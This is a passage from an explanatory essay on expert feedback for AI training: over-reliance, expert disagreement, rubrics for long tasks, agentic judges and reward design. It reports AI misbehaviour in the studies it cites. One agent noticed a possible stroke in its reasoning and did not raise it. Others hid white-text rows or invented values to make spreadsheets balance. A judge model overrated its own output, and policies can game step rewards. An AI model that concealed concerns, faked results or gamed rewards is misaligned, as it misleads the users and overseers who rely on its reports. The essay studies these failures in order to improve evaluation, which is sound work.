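People who see an AI's opinion may adopt it even when their own would have been better, a problem called over-reliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of involving a person.

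Jain and colleagues tested this by giving separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 uncertain sentences, only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

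Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI got right. On those it got wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This caused no over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model also had no training in arguing both sides.

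The researchers then showed people the evidence, collected more ratings, and took a majority vote. People were now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. The help mostly led people to accept the AI's correct answers rather than catch its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

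For our physician, this favours an assistant that shows her the line in the ward notes where a colleague stopped the aspirin, but doesn't tell her whether the summary is good. If she has to see a verdict, she could record her own first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it.

Both studies recruited people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and neither used doctors, lawyers or engineers. Experts might be harder to mislead but might also gain less from the help. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with raters who had more practice, accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A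 developer should therefore test an assistant on the experts who will use it, perhaps with planted flaws, and repeat the test as they gain experience.

### Splitting the work into parts

An assistant can also divide a task so that the expert only checks the difficult parts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answer them and give each answer a confidence score. People answered the smaller questions that scored below 80% and could override the model's other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

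On the questions the model was least confident about, splitting the task raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long stories, 18 for very difficult academic questions and 10 for factual questions that required searching. Each figure comes from at most 30 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Splitting the task made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

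A medicine list is easy to check in parts, because the physician can look at each drug separately and see whether the hospital continued, changed or stopped it. It is harder to check in parts whether the summary gives the next doctor the right impression of the patient. A legal memo could pass a check of every citation and still reach the wrong conclusion. An expert who checks the parts should therefore also read at least a sample of the work in full.

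### How long an expert's edits stay useful

Even an expert who finds real faults in a model's work may stop being able to improve it as models get better. OpenAI tested this with HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, and answers that physicians wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians. National Law Review also reports that physicians could improve the older models' answers but, without AI, wrote weaker answers than the most advanced models.

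Only seven months separate the two sets of models. If a developer had paid physicians to correct the older models' answers and then trained a newer model to imitate the corrections, the newer model's answers might have become worse. Developers should therefore label each edit collected as a demonstration with the model that wrote the draft, and check that the edits still improve on the current model's answers before reusing them.

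The scores may exaggerate how quickly the physicians fell behind. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, including its own, and HealthBench's rubrics can favour long answers, which busy physicians may be less likely to write. The conversations also contain all the information the model needs. In a hospital, even a better model will lack what the physician learned at the bedside unless someone records it, so her edits will continue to add missing facts.

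## What if experts disagree or cannot state their criteria?

Two experts with plenty of time and good tools can still grade the same work differently. The developer then has to choose which grade to train on, and the right choice depends on why the experts disagree.

### How often experts agree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on ordinary professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled work by a human professional and by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

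The researchers scored an expert's choice as 1 if she preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's and 0.5 if she called it a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0 if they choose opposite sides and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%, and agreement between the experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7%. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

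Experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. This is a problem for training, because a policy's attempts should become harder to rank as it improves. The automated grader also agreed less with experts on work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself. Some of the experts' agreement may therefore reflect a shared opinion of AI writing.

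The experts' 70.8% agreement falls within the 55% to 75% range for physicians on HealthBench, though the two studies measured agreement differently. Agreement also depends on what experts are judging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated supportive conversations. Their median reliability was 0.53 for empathy and 0.28 for fluency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although fluency sounds easier to judge. A developer should therefore measure agreement separately for each criterion.

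### Why disagreement hides a judge's accuracy

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its marks with an expert's. When the expert is wrong, a correct judge will disagree with her, and the developers will count the disagreement as the judge's error.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, nobody calls a tie, and each expert is right with probability p and makes mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

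agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts agree 70.8% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time, and no judge could reliably do better. A judge that agreed with single experts 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time.

If three such experts voted, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, making the test more accurate. The same judge, without having improved, would now agree with the experts' verdict 70% of the time, almost as often as two experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support from AI, warns against misreading this kind of result. On one of its measures, two experts agreed at a kappa of only 0.40, while two AI judges agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65. The higher figures don't mean that the judges were better than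 the experts, because averaging had removed some of the experts' individual variation.

However, if the experts apply different standards, there is no single right answer to identify by voting. A judge that agrees with only half of the experts may be applying one standard perfectly. The developer therefore has to find out why the experts disagree before using their marks to test a judge or train a policy.

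### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a draft summary for our physician's patient says "Family doctor to repeat blood tests in two weeks". The rubric asks whether the draft says who will check kidney function, and when. Our physician marks the criterion as met, and a colleague marks it as not met. There are four likely explanations:

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The colleague overlooked the sentence. | Show it to her and let her correct the mark. |
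| Ambiguous task | The rubric doesn't say whether "blood tests" is specific enough. | Say whether the draft must name kidney function. |
| Different standards | The colleague's hospital has its own clinic for patients on blood thinners, so she would not leave the check to the family doctor. | Make the criterion conditional: the clinic if there is one, and otherwise the family doctor. |
| Change over time | The colleague would have accepted the sentence last month. | Have her mark the draft again later without seeing her first mark. |

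Two physicians' marks may differ because of an error, an ambiguous rubric, a difference in standards, or a change in one physician's judgement over time. The marks alone don't show which cause applies. If both physicians write a sentence explaining their marks, the developer can usually tell the first three causes apart. Only asking a physician to judge the same case again can reveal a change over time.

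Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Dismissing the least reliable experts may not help much, because anyone can overlook a sentence. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians from the HealthBench data, overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds and short sessions to reduce mistakes. Where mistakes remain, the experts can discuss their marks, or a third person can break the tie. A majority vote is also reasonable, because there is a right answer that most of the experts will probably find.

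**The task may be ambiguous.** Missing information causes more disagreement than difficult medicine does, at least in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the conversations using labels that physicians had assigned in a separate exercise. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclearly worded, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Medical uncertainty may add so little disagreement because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit it.

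A clearer brief will not remove most disagreement, though. These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. In GDPval, experts rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified, too few to account for most of the disagreement there.

A forced choice can also create disagreement. Our physician and her colleague might both think that "blood tests" could reasonably pass or fail. If the form allows only one answer, they may choose differently even though they agree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Judging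 toxic comments is very different from medical work, but the remedy is easy to adopt. If each physician ticks both "met" and "not met", the criterion needs rewording before anyone trains on it.

Experts may understand the task perfectly and still disagree because they have different standards. Lawyers in London and New York apply different law, and a memo for a cautious bank should differ from one for a start-up willing to take risks. Doctors trained in different schools of practice may also disagree about what helps a patient.

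In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health on eight qualities. Their agreement was poor on all eight, even though they had first attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have nothing in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

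Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that she gave high marks only if the response said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while her colleague was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

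Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's standard. But once the researchers knew the rule, they could have turned it into a yes-or-no criterion that almost any judge could apply: "Says that it is an AI and not a professional." The psychiatrists would then disagree only about whether to require this statement. The developer has to decide that openly, and might require it in a chatbot for the public but not in a tool for clinicians.

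Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their approach before they start rating, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate. The developer of a product with a known use, such as a crisis line, can then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that use. This is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may be curious or in danger. The researchers also doubt that longer discussions would help, since experts might conform to the group. But the study included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show whether each one's approach reflects a school of practice or just personal habits.

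Kraus and Kroll give an example of researchers pursuing agreement for its own sake. A team classifying violence on television defined its categories so tightly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The people applying the definitions agreed with one another, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

Leaving out the cases on which experts disagree can remove the most important ones. The psychiatrists' ratings differed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least on responses about attention-deficit disorder. A developer who dropped the contested cases would have little training data left on suicide.

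Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Unless experts judge the same items more than once, a developer may mistake this inconsistency for a difference in standards between them. Suppose our physician and her colleague disagree on 22 of 100 drafts. If each also changes about 20 of her own marks when she sees the drafts again, they may share a standard but apply it unreliably.

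If our physician's second marks are higher than her first about as often as they are lower, averaging the two sets will give a more reliable result. If nearly all of them are lower, her standard has probably become stricter, perhaps because of a new guideline or a patient who came to harm. The developer should then use the newer marks and update the rubric.

### Knowing more than one can say

Asking experts to explain their marks works only if they can. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Such tacit knowledge lets people recognise a familiar face in a crowd, for instance, without being able to say how. Our physician may likewise sense that a summary will mislead the next doctor before she can point to anything wrong with it.

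Tacit knowledge was already a practical problem for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs drew conclusions from hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. To get the rules, engineers interviewed specialists, tested the program on cases and went back to the specialists when it was wrong. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum saw this slow process as the main obstacle to building such systems, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

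Rubrics bring back part of this problem, because an expert again has to turn her judgement into written rules. But a language model can interpret loosely worded criteria, and it can also learn directly from an expert's marks. Developers can therefore choose whether to ask an expert for criteria or for marks, a choice the builders of MYCIN largely lacked.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. Nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasoning on several example proposals. The researchers then tried to get a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to predict each expert's scores, counting only exact matches as correct.

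One method was model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model. The edits used a few of the expert's scored examples along with some or all of her questionnaire answers. Another method fine-tuned the model on her scores. Averaged over the nine experts, the results were as follows:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 16.1% |
| Original model, scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
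| Editing, with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and reasoning | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33.3% |

Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, made no difference for one, and raised it by 2 points for another. Fine-tuning on scores beat editing with background information for only four experts, by almost 26 points in one case, and was at most 5 points worse for the other five. Fine-tuning therefore seems most useful when an expert's judgement is far from the model's default output.

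Tacit knowledge is one explanation for why the criteria did not help. Lin and colleagues also point out that they collected the criteria after the scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising decisions they had made in some other way. The method may also be part of the reason, since most research on model editing is about changing facts, not teaching a way of judging. A larger model might make better use of the same criteria.

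Agreement also depended on which quality was being judged. Across the experts and the successive edits, the edited model matched 36% of scores for technical validity and 33% for how specific a proposal was, but only 4% for innovativeness. A reader can judge how specific a proposal is from its text, but has to know what already exists to judge whether an idea is new. Some of what looks like tacit knowledge may therefore be ordinary knowledge that nobody gave the model.

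The experts' own scores were also unstable. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. If the instability is real, even an excellent model of an expert would often miss her exact score. Criteria written months after the scoring may also describe a standard she didn't have when she scored.

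### Criteria that appear during grading

Experts sometimes can't state a criterion until they see work that breaks it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched as nine people who build products with language models used a tool for writing automatic checks. Most worked on a task in which a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

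Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them first failed any output containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another had to work out whether "no hashtags" meant leaving out "#Nike" or writing it as "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

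Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. A participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades. Consistent grades can therefore hide that an expert has changed their mind.

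The study was small, and its participants were software practitioners grading short outputs. It also did not show whether the changed criteria were better. The people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes. If our physician stops objecting to summaries that leave out why the hospital started a drug, the developer should ask whether she would accept the same omission from a junior doctor.

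### Asking better questions

These findings suggest changing the usual order of work, in which an expert writes a rubric and a judge then applies it. Our physician could first mark about 20 varied drafts, giving her reason for each mark straight away, and then use those reasons to write the rubric. Finally, she would re-mark the earliest drafts with the finished rubric, because her standard may have changed since she first marked them.

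Comparing pairs of drafts can reveal criteria that an expert would not think to list. The developer can have a model write two drafts that differ in only one way, so only that difference can explain her choice. Suppose both say that the hospital stopped a patient's aspirin, one in the first line and the other in the last paragraph. If she strongly prefers the first, she has a criterion about where to put changes in medication. Some builders of expert systems in the 1980s used a similar technique, the repertory grid, in which they asked an expert how two of three cases were alike and how the third was different.

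An expert may still be unable to explain some of her preferences. The developer should keep those preferences and use them to train the judge model, which may learn a pattern she cannot describe. The developer should not press her for a rule, because she might invent one.

This advice need not conflict with Ye and Benton's finding that a grader learns more from written feedback than from scores alone, because the two studies used different kinds of writing. Ye and Benton's grader learned from thousands of critiques, each written about a particular story while assessing it. Lin and colleagues used one questionnaire per expert, filled in after the scoring and consisting largely of general rules. In a critique, an expert can point out one mistake without knowing how she would weigh it in every other case.

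But the difference between general rules and comments on particular cases can't be the whole explanation, because the questionnaire also asked experts to explain their scores for example proposals, and adding those explanations did not help either. The number of explanations and the delay before the experts wrote them may both matter. Ye and Benton's AI expert may also write reasons that match its scores more closely than a person's would. However, human critiques improved Wang and colleagues' judges too, so the benefit is not limited to feedback written by models.

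A developer can test whether a particular expert's reasons help. Our physician might mark 200 drafts and give her reasons for each mark, and the developer could set aside 50 of the drafts. One judge would learn from her marks on the other 150, and another from both her marks and her reasons. If the second judge predicts her marks on the 50 drafts better, her reasons are worth the time she spends writing them. If it does worse, her reasons probably leave out something that her marks reflect.

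## Why do long tasks demand more of the expert?

Our physician can read a draft discharge summary and mark it in about ten minutes. Judging work that would take a professional two days is much harder. The expert has to open the files behind the work, notice problems that nobody asked about, and find the point where a long series of steps went wrong.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 130 tasks of this kind, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. Professionals with first-hand experience of the work created the tasks and estimated that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare task and 16.6 for a finance task. The median healthcare task would take between 5 and 10 hours, but a minority of very long tasks raises the average.

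Each task has a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The median rubric has 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of 30 model configurations, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still fall short of experts.

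### Problems that the request leaves out

The requests are short, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and the agent has to work out the rest from about 20 to 26 files. One asks only for a short document about a case, to be used at the next "M&M" (a morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors review cases that went badly). Some of the files are irrelevant or out of date. In one finance task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a screenshot of a later chat message raises it to 5.25%.

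In another finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund. The agent must review 13 files and say whether anything should stop the reports from going out that day. The files include the firm's rules on which price sources to use, price lists from several sources, the reports themselves and two emails.

The fund holds shares in a company called Nerovexa. A Bloomberg screen attached to an email gives the share price as 261.2 ZAr, meaning South African cents. But the table typed into the email says ZAR, the code for rand, and someone entered the price as rand. The reports therefore value the holding at about $26 million instead of $260,000.

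GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found two smaller pricing errors, which together understated the fund's value by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. But it missed the $25.7 million overstatement and wrote that it had found no other obstacle. At least three of the rubric's 20 criteria depend on finding the overstatement, so the attempt met at most 17, or 85%.

An expert who read only the agent's memo would probably think it was careful work. To find the error, she would have to compare the typed prices with the original screens, which would mean redoing part of the task.

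An agent can also notice a problem and decide not to mention it. In one healthcare task, a clinician wants a reading of a patient's blood tests before sending him home with a steroid for "textbook" Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is usually temporary. The chart also records neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that a blood vessel might be the cause, but it decided not to question the diagnosis and found the discharge reasonable. The rubric requires an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes. If the expert had written criteria only for what the clinician asked, a judge would not have known to look for the transfer.

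### When 19 criteria out of 20 are not enough

Finley and colleagues also describe a less obvious way to fail the fund task. An agent finds the Nerovexa error, states its size and recommends holding the reports, but only until someone confirms that the price is in cents. Confirming this does not correct the reports, so the firm could then send them out with the $25.7 million error still in them. Such an attempt can meet 19 of the 20 criteria.

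If training uses the share of criteria met as the reward, this attempt earns 0.95. If the other three attempts in its group earn 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, the group average is 0.80. The attempt that would release the faulty reports then has an advantage of +0.15, the largest in the group, so training makes it more likely.

Relaxing the pass mark makes models look much better. Opus 5.5's pass rates rise to 37.8% and 32.9% if an attempt may miss one criterion, and to 62.4% and 58.3% if it has to meet only 90% of them. But these higher rates don't show whether the missed criteria are trivial or as serious as releasing the reports.

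The expert can help by identifying the decisive criteria. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 tasks from investment banking, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Its rubrics give "critical" criteria a weight of 10 and optional ones a weight of 1. Bankers reviewed each critical criterion to confirm that they could not send a client work that failed it. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model that did best in the study, met all the critical criteria in only 2% of tasks.

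If every attempt that misses a critical criterion got a reward of zero, most groups would therefore contain only zeros. A developer could instead halve the rewards of these attempts. The attempt that would release the faulty reports would then get 0.475, less than the 0.85 for an attempt that handles the error correctly but misses three minor criteria. The halved rewards would still differ from one another, so training could use those attempts too.

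### How a judge's mistakes add up

An all-or-nothing rule also makes a judge's small mistakes expensive. If the judge makes its mistakes independently, then:

chance of passing a perfect deliverable = accuracy on each criterion ^ number of criteria

A judge that is right on 98% of criteria sounds reliable, but with 50 criteria it passes a perfect deliverable only 0.98^50 = 36% of the time. The chance falls quickly as rubrics get longer:

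| Judge's accuracy on each criterion | 20 criteria | 50 criteria | 150 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 90% | 78% | 47% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 5% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.05% |

Suppose a policy produces 16 perfect deliverables, and the 98%-accurate judge marks each one against 50 criteria. About six pass all 50 and ten fail, so training makes six of them more likely and ten less likely, even though all 16 are equally good. Random errors like these may cancel out over enough attempts, but long attempts are expensive to run.

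Giving partial credit greatly reduces the problem. With the same judge and rubric, a perfect deliverable scores 98% on average, and its score usually varies by only about 2 percentage points. An expert can also limit the all-or-nothing rule to a few decisive criteria. With five such criteria, the judge would pass a perfect deliverable 90% of the time.

In practice, a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that opens the wrong spreadsheet may get ten criteria wrong at once and none wrong on the next deliverable, so it would pass perfect work more often than the table suggests. Partial credit does not fix a repeated mistake, because a policy can still learn to exploit the mistake.

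### Judges that open the files

A judge that reads only the agent's final message cannot check whether a spreadsheet works. So for long tasks, researchers use agentic judges, which can open files, run programs and recalculate numbers before marking each criterion.

In Finley and colleagues' study, the judge is an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. It works in the same environment as the agent it is marking and can read the record of what that agent did. It is instructed to cite evidence for each mark and not to accept the agent's own description of a file as proof. It may take 90 seconds per criterion, or 75 minutes for a rubric with 50 criteria.

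Lau and colleagues explain that access to the original files matters because converting a spreadsheet to plain text usually keeps the numbers but loses the formulas. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to build a spreadsheet showing how a merger would affect earnings under different ways of paying for it. It did the calculations in a separate program and pasted in the results, so nothing would change if a banker entered a new purchase price. The spreadsheet scored 22 out of 100, but a judge that saw only the numbers could not have noticed the fault.

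Some faults are even harder to see. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build complete financial models of companies. One agent used about 88 hidden rows, formatted in white text, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. Others inserted implausible, invented values to make balance sheets balance. An expert would have to inspect individual cells to find such faults, so a judge needs to do the same.

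The three studies differ in how well they tested their judges:

| | Finley and colleagues | Lau and colleagues | Krumdick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 130 in healthcare and finance | 100 in investment banking | 25 in financial modelling |
| Average time for a professional | 13.6 and 16.6 hours (estimated) | 5 hours | 18.3 hours (measured on 10 tasks) |
| Criteria per task | median of 47.5 and 57.5 | average of 150 | up to 140 |
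| Judge model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Agreement with experts | not reported | 88.2% of marks | correlation of 0.62 between scores |

The strongest evidence comes from investment banking, where the judge's marks matched the bankers' 88.2% of the time (kappa 0.76) and bankers matched one another 84.6% of the time. With 88.2% agreement, the judge would almost never pass a perfect deliverable if passing required meeting all 150 criteria. But Lau and colleagues score each deliverable by the weighted share of criteria it meets, and random errors mostly cancel out over that many criteria.

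They also asked bankers to judge, without the rubrics, whether AI-made deliverables were nearly good enough to send to a boss. Deliverables that scored at least 80 out of 100 on the rubrics were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those with lower scores. A deliverable that one banker accepted was 3.68 times as likely to be acceptable to a second. The researchers chose the cut-off of 80 because it worked best on these ratings, so it may predict new ones less well.

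In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the rubrics helped the judge a great deal but did not make it reliable. They raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but it still scored the agents' work higher than the experts did. Training that compares attempts at a task can tolerate a judge that scores them all too high by the same amount, but not one that misses a serious fault in some. The correlation of 0.62 doesn't show which kind of judge this is, because it covers different tasks and models rather than several attempts at the same task.

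Krumdick and colleagues also found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overrated its own work when acting as the judge. This is a reason for caution about Surge's ranking, because its judge and its top-ranked model both come from Anthropic. Finley and colleagues report no comparison of their judge with human graders, so their pass rates could be too high or too low. The judge probably doesn't fail good work very often. To pass even a quarter of perfect deliverables with 50 criteria each, it would have to recognise about 97% of the criteria that had been met, assuming its mistakes were independent. But it could still pass bad work.

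Some early evidence suggests that such judges can also support training. Lau and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 3 4B and 32B, on 80 of their tasks with rubric scores as the only reward, then tested them on the other 20. The smaller model's average score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 out of 1, and the larger one's from 0.03 to as much as 0.14. The researchers looked through the trained models' attempts and found no reward hacking. However, no banker would accept work that scores 0.14, and models that start near zero can gain a lot just by learning to use the tools.

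### The cost of grading and of building rubrics

If an expert can grade an attempt in 5% of the time it takes to do the task, a 14-hour task takes 42 minutes to grade. A group of 16 attempts takes 16 × 0.7 = 11.2 hours to grade, and the expert has to grade a new group each time training returns to the task. At this rate, the roughly 100,000 scored attempts that Ye and Benton used for direct training would take 70,000 hours to grade, or about 34 years of full-time work.

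The 5% figure may be too low. Krumdick and colleagues found that experts needed an average of 18.3 hours to build a financial model and more than 2.5 hours to grade one, or about 14% as long. At that rate, grading the 16 attempts would take 31 hours. The experts had also expected building the models to take about 30% less time than it did, so the estimates of how long Surge's tasks take may be too low as well.

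The expert's time also costs far more than the agent's. Opus 5.5's attempts at the healthcare tasks cost $7.10 each on average, so 16 of them would cost about $114. If an expert charges $100 an hour, 11.2 hours of grading would cost $1,120.

Using a judge avoids most of this work, but experts first have to prepare the task and its rubric. The 172 bankers who built the investment-banking tasks spent more than 5,700 hours on them, including reviews, grading and unused drafts. That is at least 57 hours per finished task, or about 11 times as long as doing the task once.

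Much of the work went into deciding what to check. When committees of bankers reviewed the same deliverables, they pointed out very different flaws and struggled to agree on rubrics. The researchers then gave them criteria drafted by a language model, templates for common types of task, and target weights for each category. Even so, the rubrics grew to more than 100 criteria, because the bankers kept finding important details that shorter versions left out.

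The value of this preparation depends on how often the developer will use the task. If grading took 14% of the time needed for a five-hour banking task, experts could grade about 80 attempts by hand in the same 57 hours. A developer who wants only a few dozen judgements might do better to have experts grade the work directly. But training can easily use more than 80 attempts per task, and the expert can reuse parts of a rubric for similar tasks.

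### Which step caused the result?

A grade for a finished attempt doesn't show which steps made it good or bad. Working this out is called credit assignment. GRPO doesn't do it and instead applies an attempt's advantage equally to everything the model wrote. On long tasks, that can include many decisions. The agents in Lau and colleagues' study called the underlying model up to 539 times per task.

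Suppose an agent on the fund task reads the pricing rules carefully and finds both smaller errors, but then mistakenly takes Nerovexa's currency from the typed table. Its reward is low, so training discourages the careful reading along with the mistake. This should even out over many attempts, because careful reading will appear more often in successful ones. But long tasks produce few successful attempts, and each attempt takes hours.

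An all-or-nothing reward makes this worse, because if every attempt in a group fails, training learns nothing from the group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the chance of this happening. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, then:

chance that all attempts get the same reward = p^n + (1 − p)^n

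If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. At 0.6%, the median model's pass rate on Surge's healthcare tasks, this happens 95% of the time. The share would be even higher if the model's few successes came from the same easy tasks.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested rewards that show finer differences. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do one step of a longer process, rewriting a user's question so that a search system would find documents that answer it. The search system and the model that wrote the final answer stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the rewriting.

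To build the reward, experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the new question keeps the original meaning, keeps important names and dates, is specific enough, and is well formed. A judge scored questions from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The researchers combined these scores with an automatic score for how high the documents containing a known answer appeared in the results.

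| Reward used in training | Groups with differing rewards | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | n/a | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail, from search results | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded score, from search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded score plus expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Training on pass-or-fail rewards gave worse results than leaving the question unchanged. The graded search score let the policy learn from six times as many groups, but its results only matched those from the original question. Results improved on the original only when the reward also included the experts' criteria. Varied rewards therefore help, but they also have to guide the policy in the right direction. Two judges not used in training also gave the final answers slightly higher scores.

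However, the gain was small, and the test used general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones. Each attempt was also a single short rewrite, so the experiment does not show that the method would work across hundreds of steps.

For a longer task, a developer can reward the result, individual steps, or both. Rewarding the result lets the policy find its own method, and the expert only has to recognise a good outcome. Partial credit for the result makes more groups useful, but that credit still applies to the whole attempt. Rewarding steps shows more precisely what to change, but the expert has to judge many more things and may penalise a sound method she would not have used.

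Policies can also learn to collect rewards for steps without doing the task well. If an expert rewards an agent for opening the Bloomberg screens, the policy may learn to open them without reading the prices. It would be safer to reward something that the agent must produce along the way, such as a correct list of each price and its original currency. The developer should also reward progress only once:

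reward for a step = progress after the step − progress before it

If finding the Nerovexa error counts as 0.3 of the task, an agent earns 0.3 for finding it. The agent loses that 0.3 if it deletes the finding and regains it if it finds the error again, so repeating the step earns nothing extra.

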